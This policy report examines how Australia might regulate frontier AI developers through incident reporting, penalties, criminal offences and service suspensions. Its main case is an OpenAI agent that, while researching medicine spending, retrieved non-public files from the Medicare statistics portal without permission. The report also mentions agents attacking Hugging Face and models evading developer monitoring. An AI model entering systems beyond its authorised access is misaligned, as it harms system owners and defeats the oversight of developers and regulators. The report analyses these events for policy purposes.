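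A developer whose home government has forbidden access cannot obey both countries, so the law should excuse it from a fine but keep the delay. If the ban allows, the law should accept testing by an approved firm in the developer's own country instead. Delay is also risky, because Australian banks and hospitals may need the new model to find weaknesses in their own systems before attackers elsewhere use it to find them. The regulator could let a short list of such organisations use the model under supervision while the two governments negotiate.

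## Incident reports and other ways to learn what happened

Independent tests show what a model can do under conditions the testers choose. A regulator relies mostly on developers to report what models have done outside those tests. No Australian law required OpenAI to report that its agent had entered the Medicare statistics portal, and the company took almost three months to do so.

### The Medicare portal incident

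On 23 November 2026 Katy Gallagher, the minister for government services, tabled in parliament almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the incident. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses them to reconstruct what happened.

The agent ran on an experimental model that OpenAI used for internal training and evaluation, without the full safeguards of its public products. Its task was to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026). It tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then retrieved both public and non-public files from the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, run by the agency Services Australia. This happened between about 4 and 5 am on 19 June in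 eastern Australia, when it was still 18 June in California, so many accounts give the earlier date.

The material consisted of aggregate health statistics and internal file names. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, and the government believes the agent obtained no personal information.

| Date in Australia | Event | Days since access |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gets into the portal | 0 |
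| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident | 54 |
| 10 September, 2.42 am | OpenAI emails a Services Australia inbox meant for tip-offs from the public | 83 |
| 11 September, 2.12 pm | Agency staff find the email during a daily check | 84 |
| 14 September | Staff start to check whether the reported weakness is real | 87 |
| 15 September | They confirm it and tell the Australian Signals Directorate | 88 |
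| 19 September | The prime minister's office, the safety institute and the National Cyber Security Coordinator have heard | 92 |
| 22 September | OpenAI gives officials a technical briefing | 95 |
| 24 September | Albanese announces the incident | 97 |

OpenAI took 54 days to detect the incident and another 29 to notify anyone in Australia. It discovered the incident while searching the records of billions of training and evaluation runs. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the company began this search after its agents attacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July. OpenAI might have had no reason to search those records if that attack hadn't happened.

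Kobie (2026), in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’ for OpenAI*, reports that the company attributed the 29 days to "validating and investigating the facts". Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the email arrived, according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. When they met, the company's security team had known for about three weeks.

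A reporting deadline could have shortened only the 29 days, because a company cannot report what it has not noticed. If the clock had started on 12 August, a 72-hour deadline would have fallen on 15 August and a 15-day deadline on 27 August. Even with the 72-hour deadline, Australia would have known nothing for 57 days. To shorten the first 54 days, the law has to require developers to monitor their agents as they run, a requirement that belongs with the controls on internal deployment.

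The government also lost time after the email arrived. OpenAI had written to an inbox that staff checked once a day, and its message about a "security vulnerability" went unread for almost 36 hours. Staff read it on a Friday afternoon and began checking the claim on Monday. Senior offices learned of it nine days after OpenAI sent the email. If OpenAI had met a 72-hour deadline by writing to the same inbox, and the agency had been just as slow, those offices would have heard on 24 August.

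An earlier audit by the Australian National Audit Office (ANAO) found Services Australia's arrangements for managing cyber incidents "partly effective", according to CyberMaterial. The ANAO records that the agency agreed to ten recommendations.

Officials still needed more information after reading the email. Gallagher said the government was not confident that it knew what the agent had done until the briefing on 22 September, according to WSVN's *OpenAI’s breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese*. The tabled messages also show government staff worrying that OpenAI would announce the incident before they were ready.

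### The rapid review

The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet carried out the rapid review with five other bodies, including Services Australia. The government published the recommendations but withheld the findings, so outsiders cannot see how the reviewers judged Services Australia, which was helping to run the review.

Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) quotes the main passages on reporting. Recommendation 3 is that the government consider "mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting" that would include cyber incidents caused by agents and "misaligned behaviour", meaning a model acting against its developer's intentions. Albanese has said that the AI standards will set out how companies must notify the government. Recommendation 4 covers legal protection for companies that report incidents, including near misses. Recommendation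 8 is that officials consider changes to criminal law, including a "failure to prevent" offence.

Several recommendations apply to the government itself. Agencies should get clearer instructions on when to escalate a cyber report, and should disconnect systems that do not need to be online. The bodies responsible for national crisis plans must say by the end of 2026 how AI could affect the emergencies those plans cover. This revises the approach of the December 2025 National AI Plan, in which the Department of Industry, Science and Resources expected existing crisis arrangements to handle major AI incidents.

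### What developers told the Australian inquiry

Anthropic and OpenAI both told the parliamentary committee in October that they would welcome a law requiring them to report breaches by their agents. Both acknowledged that notifying was currently their choice, according to a Reuters report carried by The Standard.

Jason Kwon of OpenAI said the company now monitors models in real time during testing, and that an alarm goes off if a model uses the internet unexpectedly. According to Infobae, he said this let OpenAI tell the New South Wales government about another improper access within 48 hours. If so, a 72-hour deadline is practical for a company with good monitoring. But an alarm catches only the behaviour its designers thought to look for, and the committee had only Kwon's word for how well it works.

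Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, said the company had reviewed hundreds of millions of conversation records after the Hugging Face attack and found no similar cases on Australian sites. This is somewhat reassuring, but a search of conversations could miss an agent in a training run, which is where OpenAI's agent went wrong, and no outsider has repeated the search. A regulator could ask for the search terms, the dates and types of activity covered, and a sample of the records Anthropic examined and dismissed.

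### Deadlines and definitions elsewhere

California requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days, and from January 2027 New York will require it within 72 hours, as The Paypers notes. The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and the code of practice sets fixed deadlines.

| | California | New York | EU code |
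|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a report | Catastrophic harm; death or injury after theft of weights or loss of control; a model deceiving its developer in a way that raises catastrophic risk | Much the same events | Serious harm to health, property, the environment, fundamental rights or critical infrastructure; serious cyber security breaches |
| First report due | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days depending on the harm, with 5 for a serious cyber security breach |
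| Who receives it | Office of Emergency Services | A new state office, DIGIT | The Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Would it have covered the Medicare incident? | Probably not | Probably not | Doubtful |

The last row matters more to Australia than the differences between the deadlines. Nobody died or was injured because of the Medicare intrusion, and there is no sign that the agent deceived OpenAI in the way the Californian definition requires, so OpenAI could have complied with California's SB 53 without telling anyone. Under the EU code, the company could have argued that the breach was not serious, or that a model still in training was outside the Act. An Australian law that copied both New York's 72-hour deadline and its definition would therefore not cover the intrusion that prompted it.

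Schwab and colleagues cite a comparison by Gomez and others, which found further omissions in the Californian and EU rules. The rules do not require reports of near misses, and they do not add together related incidents that are each too small to count. They also do not let officials treat an incident as more urgent because its harm would be irreversible. Schwab and colleagues found the same gaps in middle powers' rules, so the lack of a domestic frontier developer does not fully explain them.

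### Drafting the duty

An Australian definition should apply at every stage from training onwards, and could cover any event in which:

- a model enters a computer system without permission, or copies or changes data there that it had no right to touch;
- a model evades its developer's controls or monitoring, except in a test designed to provoke this;
- someone steals a frontier model's weights or gains access to them without permission;
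- a model gives someone substantial help with a serious crime despite its safeguards;
- a model contributes to a death, a serious injury or the failure of an essential service.

A near miss is an event that would have met one of these descriptions but for a safeguard, a person's intervention or luck. The agent's failed attempt to get non-public data from the Institute of Health and Welfare is an example. In September Marles described the agent's contact with the institute and two other government sites as "entirely normal". The later timeline, which includes the failed attempt, suggests that this was too generous. The institute's defences worked, but its staff would still want to know that an agent had tested them.

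Developers would object that a duty to report every near miss could overwhelm the regulator, since agents constantly run into blocked pages and most of these encounters are insignificant. The law could require individual reports only when an agent tries to get past a block on a government system or essential service, and quarterly totals for the rest. If several small events involve the same model and the same behaviour, the developer should report them together as one incident. For example, if a model makes failed attempts on ten hospitals in a week, the developer should phone the regulator, even if each attempt looks trivial.

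The reporting period should start when the developer has reasonable grounds to suspect an incident. If it started only after the developer had confirmed the facts, OpenAI could have spent its 29 days on validation without being late. The bill that New York legislators passed in June 2025 offers suitable wording, because its 72 hours could start once a developer knew enough for a "reasonable belief" that an incident had occurred. The law should also specify whose knowledge counts, or a company could argue that it knew nothing until its chief lawyer had read the file. The law could count the knowledge of anyone who works on security or monitoring, and treat an automatic alarm as knowledge if nobody has looked at it within two days.

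For an incident involving an Australian system, Australia could require the developer to phone within 24 hours and send a written report within 72. An incident abroad, such as an AI agent breaking into a hospital's computers in Brazil, also matters to Australia if the same model is sold in Australia, but it is less urgent. Australia could require the developer to send a copy of whatever it reports to a foreign authority or, if no foreign law requires a report, to send its own within 15 days.

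Developers need a single place to report incidents, and it must answer at any hour. Until the regulator has enough staff for this, the Australian Signals Directorate's cyber security hotline could take the calls. Whoever answers should give the developer a reference number, warn the owner of the affected system and tell the safety institute the same day. If the developer gets no reference number within two hours, it should have to call again. OpenAI's email stayed unread for a day and a half partly because nobody had to confirm receiving it.

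The first report should be short, and the developer should be free to mark any answer unknown. It should list the affected system, the time of the event, the exact model, whether the model is still running, what it read or changed, and an engineer officials can call. The developer should state plainly that its own model caused the incident, so that officials don't mistake the report for an ordinary tip about a software flaw. It should send technical details through a secure channel, since a description of an unrepaired weakness would help other attackers.

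The report should also state the date the incident happened and the date the company first had reason to suspect it. If the regulator publishes the time between these dates for each developer every year, customers and legislators can see which companies monitor their agents well. A developer with poor monitoring might report few incidents and look safe, so the regulator should publish the number of reports together with these detection times.

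Updates can follow the EU code, under which a company reports at least every four weeks while an incident remains unresolved and sends a final report within 60 days of resolving it. For an intrusion into a government system, weekly updates would be better during the first month. The law should let the affected agency repair its system before it or the company publishes technical details. It should also set a deadline, perhaps 30 days, for telling the public at least that an incident occurred, because embarrassed officials could otherwise postpone the announcement indefinitely.

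### Limited-use protection

The parliamentary committee has recommended limited-use protection so that fear of penalties does not discourage reports. If OpenAI had reported the portal incident on 15 August under such a rule, officials could have used the report to close the portal, warn other agencies and search their logs, but not as evidence in a case to penalise OpenAI for the intrusion. A regulator could still have demanded OpenAI's records under its ordinary powers and brought a case based on those.

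Australia already requires some businesses to report ransomware payments and limits how officials may use those reports. In 2023 the government proposed limits on sharing reports of cyber attacks between agencies so that victims would come forward, according to BusinessLIVE's *Australia beefs up cyber defences after rise in attacks* (2023). The Cyber Security Act 2024 put limits of this kind into law. They cover information that companies volunteer to the National Cyber Security Coordinator and compulsory reports of ransomware payments. Businesses with a turnover of at least A$3 million must report such payments within 72 hours (Protiviti, 2026).

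The rapid review's recommendation 4 suggests protections for AI developers and others "analogous to existing Limited Use protections". Head Topics adds that companies can expect some protection from penalties if they report on time. That would go further, because a company might escape a penalty even if the regulator proved its case with independent evidence. Ministers should say which protection they intend.

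Opponents of limited use say that it shields misconduct. A developer that had ignored its own engineers' warnings could file a quick report and then claim that everything the regulator later found had come from it. Legislators should worry more about this if the protection extends to evidence that officials discover because of the report. The regulator may then have to prove that it would have found each document anyway, and a large company could litigate that for years. If the protection doesn't extend that far, the company gains less from reporting, since the regulator can read the report and immediately demand the underlying logs.

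The objection also has force because the case for protecting a report is weaker when the reporting company caused the harm. A hospital that reports a ransomware attack is the victim of a crime, whereas OpenAI's own agent carried out the intrusion.

The Medicare case is weak evidence for limited-use protection. OpenAI said that it was checking facts, and nothing in the public record suggests that it held back for fear of a fine. The police told the parliamentary inquiry that they had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. The protection would probably help most with near misses, which a regulator can rarely discover any other way and would seldom want to punish.

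NASA's reporting scheme for pilots offers a workable compromise. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, but the protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. Australia could protect the report itself but leave the logs and other records open to the regulator. The company should lose the protection if it reports late, leaves out something important, or knew about the danger and did nothing. Injured people should still be able to sue using evidence they get through the courts. The statute should also specify whether an incident report counts as reporting a crime to the police, or the next case may go uninvestigated for the same reason.

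### Formal demands for information

A regulator that relies on reports hears only about events that a developer has noticed and classified as incidents. A regulator with the power to demand information can also ask its own questions. The EU AI Act lets the Commission require documents and information from developers of general-purpose models and fine them for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The Commission first used this power in August 2026. Each demand must state its legal basis, its purpose, the information required and the deadline.

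Such a demand might have helped in the Medicare case. Once the Hugging Face attack was public in July, an Australian regulator could have asked every frontier developer whether any of its agents had entered Australian systems without permission since January. If answers had been due in two weeks, OpenAI would have had to search its records for Australian addresses first. With billions of runs to search, it might not have found the case much before 12 August, but it would have had no excuse for waiting until September to report it. A regulator should send a question like this to all developers whenever one of them has a serious incident, because companies train their agents in similar ways.

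The answers depend on the records a company keeps. A developer that deletes its agents' logs after 30 days can truthfully say it has no record of what they did months earlier, so the law must also set a minimum period for keeping logs. Officials may not know enough to ask the right question. A developer may interpret the question narrowly and leave out an agent run by a contractor, or say that American law forbids an answer. Australia also has no automatic right to see what a developer tells the European Commission, because the EU Act requires the Commission to keep such material confidential.

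### Whistleblowers employed abroad

An employee can reveal what a company has left out of its answers, such as an unlisted model or an alarm that managers told staff to ignore. Most of the employees who could reveal such things work in California, where an Australian whistleblower law gives them little practical protection. For example, an Australian court could hardly order an American company to rehire an engineer in San Francisco.

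California's SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents when they report certain dangers and breaches of the Act to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or particular people inside the company. The Act concerns catastrophic risk, does not list foreign regulators among the recipients, and leaves out most other staff, who might notice an incident by accident. An engineer who knew about the Medicare portal in August and wrote to the Australian government could not have relied on it.

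The threat of losing money can keep people quiet even when the law protects them. Until 2024 OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. The company dropped the practice after journalists exposed it.

Australia could require developers that sell there not to punish anyone, in any country, for giving information to the Australian regulator. If a developer broke the rule, the regulator could act against its Australian business. The regulator could also offer an encrypted channel for anonymous reports, as the EU's AI Office does, and help informants with legal costs. The US Securities and Exchange Commission also pays informants, including those who live abroad, between 10 and 30 per cent of the larger penalties it collects. An AI engineer may give up shares worth millions of dollars by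 speaking out, and a reward could offset some of that loss, though rewards also attract weak claims.

Whistleblowers usually know only what their own team did, and can misread it. They may also break American export controls if they send technical files abroad. The regulator should tell them to describe what they saw and where the records are, and then obtain the documents with a formal demand. Whistleblowers can't help if nobody inside the company has noticed an incident, or if everyone who has is afraid to speak.

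### Deployers, security agencies and other governments

Banks, hospitals and power companies can report what a model does in their own systems. Some operators of critical infrastructure must already report cyber incidents, as CNA's *AI accelerating cyber threats, making regional cooperation crucial* notes. They must report the most serious ones within 12 hours. But these duties come from cybersecurity laws, so they don't cover a model that gives dangerous medical advice while every computer works normally. Adding a question about whether an AI model was involved, and which one, would improve the existing reports at almost no cost.

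A deployer sees only its own part of the problem. If an agent makes the same unauthorised payment at six banks, each bank may blame its own settings, and only somebody who reads all six reports will suspect the model. Deployers also cannot report on an unreleased model. In the Medicare case, Services Australia owned the system that the agent entered but was not a customer, and it did not notice for 83 days.

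The Australian Signals Directorate watches networks for attacks and issued more than 4,400 warnings of possibly malicious activity in the past year, 80 per cent more than the year before. Its October 2026 threat report listed the unintended actions of AI agents as a new danger, according to The Straits Times' *Australia warns of ‘unprecedented’ AI threat*. But the directorate learned about the Medicare intrusion from Services Australia, and Albanese asked the inquiry to find out why security agencies had missed it. An agent can look like any other researcher until it does something forbidden, and a single visitor to an old statistics portal is easy to overlook.

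Developers could make detection easier by having their agents identify themselves to the websites they visit. An agent that is already breaking rules might not identify itself, but the practice would help officials tell ordinary visits from suspicious ones. The directorate may be unable to share intelligence about what happens inside a foreign laboratory with the regulator, or let the regulator cite it in court, without exposing the source.

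A foreign government may learn of an incident first when the incident affects several countries or when that government's own law requires a report. SB 53 lets Californian officials pass incident reports to the state's governor and legislature, other state agencies and the federal government, but it does not mention foreign governments. Australia's agreement with Britain to share information about AI risks is more useful, but Britain has no reporting law either and can share only what developers tell it.

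The federal government can also learn about incidents from Australia's states. OpenAI told New South Wales within 48 hours about an agent in one of the state's systems, while Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report* shows how long it took to pass on the news about Medicare even between federal offices. A national reporting law should require state agencies to forward such a notice to the federal regulator on the day they receive it, because the next system the agent enters may be in another state.

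## Penalties, liability and orders to suspend a service

A regulator with evidence of a breach needs a sanction it can enforce against a company in California. The Standard reports that Albanese has promised the Australian regulator will be able to impose "significant penalties". Ministers have not said whether it could suspend a service.

### From a public notice to a suspension

The table runs roughly from mild to severe, though a large damages award can cost a company more than a fine.

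| Sanction | What someone must prove | Reach when the developer's staff and assets are abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Public notice | The regulator needs evidence of a breach and should hear the company first | Any developer, since the notice needs no cooperation |
| Compliance order | A breach, or a risk that the statute describes | Developers that want to keep local customers, contracts or property |
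| Fine | A breach, usually on the balance of probabilities | Local assets, and money that local customers owe the developer |
| Exclusion from government purchasing | The supplier fails a published condition | Any supplier, because the government simply stops buying |
| Civil liability | The developer's fault or defective product caused the claimant's loss | Local assets, and often assets abroad |
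| Criminal liability | Every element of the offence, beyond reasonable doubt | Local assets, and individuals who visit the country or whom another state extradites |
| Restriction of the service | A serious risk, or repeated disobedience | Hosted services, through the developer, internet providers or app stores |

A compliance order specifies what the developer must do and by when. It also simplifies any later case, because a missed deadline is easier to prove than poor safeguards.

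Even a simple case can take years. In 2023 Australia's eSafety Commissioner fined X A$610,500 for failing to answer questions about child abuse material. X argued that the duty to answer had ended when Twitter Inc., which had received the questions, merged into X Corp. The Federal Court rejected this argument in October 2024, and X lost its appeal in July 2025. An AI statute should say that a developer's duties pass to whichever company takes it over.

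American courts generally refuse to collect another country's fines. California's law on foreign money judgments excludes fines and penalties, but it lets courts enforce an ordinary damages award if the foreign court had jurisdiction and treated the defendant fairly. If a developer has no assets in Australia, an injured Australian company may be able to collect its damages in San Francisco even if the regulator cannot collect its fine.

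The injured company would first have to win its case in Australia, which is difficult if the evidence is in the developer's logs. New EU product liability rules reduce this difficulty for individuals. They apply to products sold from 9 December 2026, treat software as a product, and let a court presume a defect if the manufacturer withholds evidence. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the claimant can sue its importer or authorised representative instead. A middle power that already requires developers to appoint a local representative could likewise let claimants sue that representative, though few firms would take the role unless the developer promised to reimburse them.

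Australia's Digital Duty of Care, which covers AI chatbots, gives individuals a right to sue. The Straits Times' *US criticises Australia social media law as harming free speech* says the communications minister conceded this to win votes in parliament. The right to sue would help the family of a teenager whom a chatbot had encouraged to harm himself, but it is poorly suited to an incident like the Medicare intrusion, which caused little measurable loss.

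A government needs the least proof when it excludes a company from its own purchasing. In February 2025 Australia banned DeepSeek's products from federal government devices on security advice, without having to show that the company had broken any law. DeepSeek lost little from the ban because it had hardly any government business.

### Fines in the EU and New York

Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission can fine a developer of general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission must show that the developer broke the Act intentionally or negligently, gave false or incomplete information, refused access for an evaluation, or disobeyed a demand for corrective measures. Those measures can include reducing a risk, restricting the model's availability, or withdrawing or recalling the model. The Commission may first open a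 "structured dialogue" and make the developer's promises binding. A developer can challenge a fine before the EU's Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase it.

New York's attorney general will be able to seek up to $1 million for a developer's first violation and $3 million for each later one. The version of the law that legislators passed in June 2025 set these limits at $10 million and $30 million. California's maximum is $1 million per violation.

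The next table applies each maximum to the hypothetical developer from the discussion of thresholds, with worldwide revenue of $40 billion a year.

| Law | Maximum fine | How long the developer takes to earn it |
|---|---|---|
| Australia's Digital Duty of Care (5 per cent) | $2 billion | 18 days |
| EU AI Act (3 per cent) | $1.2 billion | 11 days |
| New York, later violation | $3 million | 39 minutes |
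| New York, first violation; California | $1 million | 13 minutes |
| South Korea (30 million won) | About $20,000 | 16 seconds |

A state can allege several violations at once, but it would need more than a thousand to match the EU's maximum fine. The EU's cap on fines is never below €15 million, and this floor matters more to small developers. It equals about 8 per cent of the $200 million annual revenue of the open-weight laboratory in the same example.

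Neither law has much of an enforcement record. New York's is not yet in force. The Commission has had its powers for only four months, and it usually takes far longer to get from a first demand for information to a fine. For example, it opened a case against X under the EU's law on online platforms in December 2023 and fined the company €120 million two years later. A government that copies the EU's figures should therefore not expect them to change a developer's behaviour in the first year.

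### Whether fines can deter very rich companies

The AI researcher Toby Walsh said in November that governments had already tried fining technology companies, and that it is "almost impossible to fine them enough", according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). Some evidence supports his view. When news broke in 2019 that the US government would fine Facebook $5 billion over privacy, the company's share price rose, because investors had feared something worse.

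Walsh is right about flat fines like New York's. A percentage fine grows with the company, so it can still hurt a rich one, but its effect depends heavily on the chance of being caught. Suppose a safeguard would cost the developer with $40 billion in revenue $300 million a year, and the regulator detects one breach in five. Even if every detected breach led to the EU's maximum fine of $1.2 billion, the expected fine would be $240 million, and skipping the safeguard would be cheaper. Raising the maximum to 5 per cent would increase the expected fine to $400 million. Detecting half of all breaches would increase it to $600 million at the current maximum, so a regulator with a limited budget may get more deterrence from inspectors than from a higher percentage.

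Courts and regulators rarely impose the maximum, however. A statute can help by adding a penalty for each day a breach continues and by letting the court take away any profit the company made from it. Australian courts already try to set penalties high enough that a company won't treat them as a cost of doing business. A smaller country also faces an upper limit on fines, because 5 per cent of a developer's worldwide revenue could be several times what it earns there, and it might leave rather than pay.

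Walsh proposes making the people in charge of AI companies criminally liable. An executive cannot pass a prison sentence on to shareholders, but Australia would have to get the executive into an Australian court. The United States normally extradites people only for conduct that is also a serious crime under American law, and it has no federal offence of failing to control an AI model. A charge might keep the executive from travelling to Australia, and perhaps to countries with broader extradition arrangements. It would be more practical to require a named executive to certify the company's reports to the regulator, because knowingly making false statements to officials is a crime in many countries.

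### The "failure to prevent" offence

Existing Australian criminal law is poorly suited to AI agents. The basic federal offence of unauthorised access to restricted data requires that a person intend the access and know that it is unauthorised. It would be difficult to prove that anyone at OpenAI intended its agent to enter the Medicare portal. Information Age reported that the federal police told parliament they saw "no identified need" for further action at this stage. Albanese did not directly answer when reporters asked whether OpenAI had escaped charges because it had not technically broken the law.

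The government has asked officials to explore a new offence for a company that develops a model which "engages in harmful conduct", if the company "fails to take reasonable steps to prevent that harm". The officials are also considering criminal penalties for the worst breaches of regulation, and could recommend either or both. Nobody has published a draft.

The name "failure to prevent" comes from bribery law. Under the UK's Bribery Act 2010, a company commits an offence if somebody acting on its behalf pays a bribe to win it business, even if no director knew. The company has a defence if it proves it had adequate procedures to prevent bribery. The offence applies to foreign companies that do part of their business in the UK. Australia created a similar offence for bribes to foreign officials in 2024, and the UK has extended the idea to tax evasion and fraud.

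These offences have made companies write policies and train their staff, but they have produced little case law. In 2018 an English jury convicted Skansen Interiors, a small refurbishment firm that had argued its simple controls were enough for its size. Large companies such as Rolls-Royce have settled instead, so courts have had few chances to decide what counts as adequate procedures in a big organisation.

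A bribe is already a crime by a human being, so a court can establish it before examining the company's procedures. An AI offence would differ because a model cannot form a criminal intention. The statute would have to define harmful conduct by its effects, such as entering a computer system without permission or disabling an essential service, because the term "harmful conduct" alone could include a chatbot's rude answer.

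The burden of proof also differs. The review's wording appears to make the company's failure part of the offence, so prosecutors would normally have to prove it beyond reasonable doubt, using records held in another country. The bribery laws require the company to prove its defence, which seems fairer when only the company has the records. The company would still need a way to defend itself without revealing trade secrets in open court.

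It is hard to judge whether a company took reasonable steps when its model does something nobody foresaw. Edison, in *Australia Plans New Law to Hold AI Companies Liable*, points out that the two sides could dispute whether the cause was a defective design, weak safeguards, improper use or an independent failure of the model. The government has also not said how much a company must have known to be held liable.

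Liability depends heavily on how precisely the company had to foresee the event. A court should ask whether the company could have foreseen the general danger. An engineer who gives an agent internet access and a difficult task can predict that it may try to get round a block, even though no engineer could have predicted that an agent researching skin medicines would enter that particular portal. The court should also judge the company by what people knew at the time. OpenAI could have argued that it had no warning, because its agents' attack on Hugging Face came a month after the Medicare incident. A developer whose agent did the same thing in December 2026 could not make that argument.

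Australian courts already deal with this kind of question in workplace safety cases, where a business must do what is "reasonably practicable". They weigh the likelihood and seriousness of the harm, what the business knew or should have known, and the cost and availability of precautions. The Digital Duty of Care takes the same approach (de Guzman, *Big Tech Companies May Face Billion-Dollar Fines*), so lawyers will soon have more examples from technology companies.

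Drafters could make the test more predictable by listing steps that a court must consider:

- whether the developer tested the agent for this type of behaviour;
- whether it limited the systems the agent could reach;
- whether anyone was monitoring the agent and could stop it;
- how the developer responded to earlier incidents, including those at other companies.

Without the first item, a company that avoided testing might be in a better legal position than one that tested thoroughly, because testing creates evidence that the company knew of a danger. Following a published safety framework should count in a company's favour, but it can't be a complete defence while each company writes its own framework.

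Prosecutors should reserve the criminal offence for serious harm that resulted from ignored warnings. Fines and compliance orders are quicker for other breaches, and engineers will talk less freely to investigators if any incident could lead to prosecution.

### How governments have restricted foreign services

Governments have already cut off foreign AI and platform services for limited periods. They used data protection, communications and court powers because none of them had a frontier AI law.

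| Case | Legal ground | Duration | What the company did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy and ChatGPT, 2023 | EU data protection law: no adequate legal basis for using personal data in training, poor notice to users, no age check | 4 weeks | Added notices, an age check and a way to object to the use of personal data in training |
| Brazil and X, 2024 | Disobeying Supreme Court orders to block accounts, and having no legal representative in Brazil | 39 days | Blocked the accounts, named a representative and paid R$28.6 million in fines |
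| South Korea and DeepSeek, 2025 | Personal information law: unclear privacy terms and transfers of users' data abroad | 10 weeks, for new downloads only | Revised its privacy policy |
| Indonesia and Grok, 2026 | Rules against unlawful online content, after users made sexual images of real people | About 3 weeks | Promised in writing to prevent misuse |
| Malaysia and Grok, 2026 | Communications law, over the same images | 12 days | Added safeguards |

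Italy's data protection authority issued an emergency order telling OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy. OpenAI responded by blocking Italian users from ChatGPT, though the authority had not ordered a block. In December 2024 the authority announced a €15 million fine for the original breaches. OpenAI appealed, and a court in Rome annulled the fine in March 2026. By then, the changes OpenAI had made to ChatGPT in response to the order had been in place for almost three years, so the order achieved more than the fine did.

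The Brazilian case was the harshest. Justice Alexandre de Moraes ordered internet providers to block X and set a fine of R$50,000 a day for anyone who used a virtual private network (VPN) to reach it. Three days later, a panel of five judges, including Moraes, unanimously upheld the suspension. X briefly became reachable again in September when it rerouted its traffic, and the court fined it again. Moraes took money for X's fines from the Brazilian accounts of Starlink, a satellite internet company that Elon Musk also controls. Few AI developers have a sister company with local bank accounts, and in many courts a government would have trouble defending the seizure of one company's money to pay another's fine.

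DeepSeek agreed to withdraw its app from South Korean app stores after the country's privacy commission recommended it. People who already had the app could keep using it. In April, the commission found that DeepSeek had sent users' prompts to another Chinese company without their consent, and recommended that the prompts be deleted. Downloads resumed that month.

Malaysia's regulator sent notices to X and xAI, Grok's developer, and blocked Grok after they replied mainly by pointing to their system for user complaints. Indonesia had blocked Grok a day earlier. Within a week X announced that it would stop Grok from editing pictures to show real people in revealing clothes in places where this is illegal. Other governments were pressing X over the same images, so the two blocks were probably only part of the reason. Indonesia restored access on condition that it could block Grok again after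 a further violation.

In all five cases, the company made changes and the restricted service came back within ten weeks. But the authorities were asking for notices, filters, payments or a representative, which a company can provide without retraining its model. The cases are weaker evidence about an order to remove a dangerous capability, because the removal could take months and affect customers everywhere.

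A court may also object to an order that applies outside the country. In 2024 Australia's eSafety Commissioner told X to hide a video of a stabbing in a Sydney church. X blocked it in Australia, but Australians could still see it with a VPN, so the commissioner sought its removal worldwide. The Federal Court refused to extend a temporary order, partly because it would have let Australia decide what people in other countries could see. An Australian suspension should therefore apply only to customers in Australia, even though some will get round it.

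The statute could allow an urgent suspension for, say, 14 days and require a court to approve anything longer. The ground for suspension should be a serious risk in Australia that the developer has not controlled. This is a lower threshold than the one in Anthropic's proposal for a court-ordered halt in the United States. The order must name cloud resellers as well as the developer, or business customers will keep their access through the resellers. Hospitals and other essential services need time to switch models, unless their use of the model creates the risk.

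### Open-weight models that people have already copied

A developer can switch off a hosted model within minutes, but it cannot switch off an open-weight model running on someone else's computer. In early 2023 Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted them on the internet. Meta had a legal claim to the model and asked websites to take the weights down, but copies continued to circulate.

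The Korean case shows that a suspension can still be useful when the weights are public. DeepSeek had published the weights of its R1 model in January 2025, and Koreans could legally run it throughout the ten-week suspension. But the commission was worried about data going to China, and a copy running on a Korean computer sends none there. If the danger had been what the model itself could do, suspending the app would have achieved almost nothing. Three days after the suspension began, the American company Perplexity released a retrained version of R1, which shows how quickly a developer can lose control of a model it has published.

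A regulator can make a dangerous open-weight model harder to get and use. It can order local cloud companies to stop running the model and ask the main download sites to block visitors from the country. Ansari finds that retraining removes a model's built-in safeguards but that controls on the platform running it can survive, at least for people who use such a platform. The regulator would also have to identify altered copies under new names, which could mean testing how a model behaves as well as comparing files.

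Banks, hospitals and government agencies will usually obey an instruction to stop using a particular model. This protects their customers from a model that gives dangerous advice or leaks data, but not from a criminal who uses the same model to attack them. SCL notes that the Commons committee wants offences that cover both harmful misuse of AI and activities that enable it. These could apply to somebody who sells a version of the model adapted for fraud.

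The regulator can still fine the original developer for skipping a required test before publication. It can order the developer to publish a warning, remove its own copies and hold back the next version until testers have examined it. It can also demand the developer's test results, which power companies and hospitals could use to learn which weaknesses the model is best at finding and repair those first.

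## Company withdrawal, trade pressure and loss of access

A developer that dislikes a country's rules can stop selling there, and its home government can retaliate on its behalf. The home government may also cut off the country's access for reasons unrelated to those rules. Before adopting a rule, officials can roughly estimate the risk of withdrawal by comparing what the rule would cost the developer with what the developer earns in the country.

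### Estimating a developer's response

Suppose a developer has worldwide revenue of $50 billion a year and earns 2 per cent of it, or $1 billion, in the country. If 30 per cent of that $1 billion remains after subtracting the costs the developer would save by leaving, the market is worth $300 million a year to it.

| Duty or penalty | Cost to the developer in a year | What remains of the $300 million |
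|---|---|---|
| Documentation | $5 million | $295 million |
| Change to the model | $400 million | A loss of $100 million |
| A 10 per cent chance of a fine of 3 per cent of worldwide revenue | $150 million on average | $150 million |
| The same fine, if certain | $1.5 billion | A loss of $1.2 billion |

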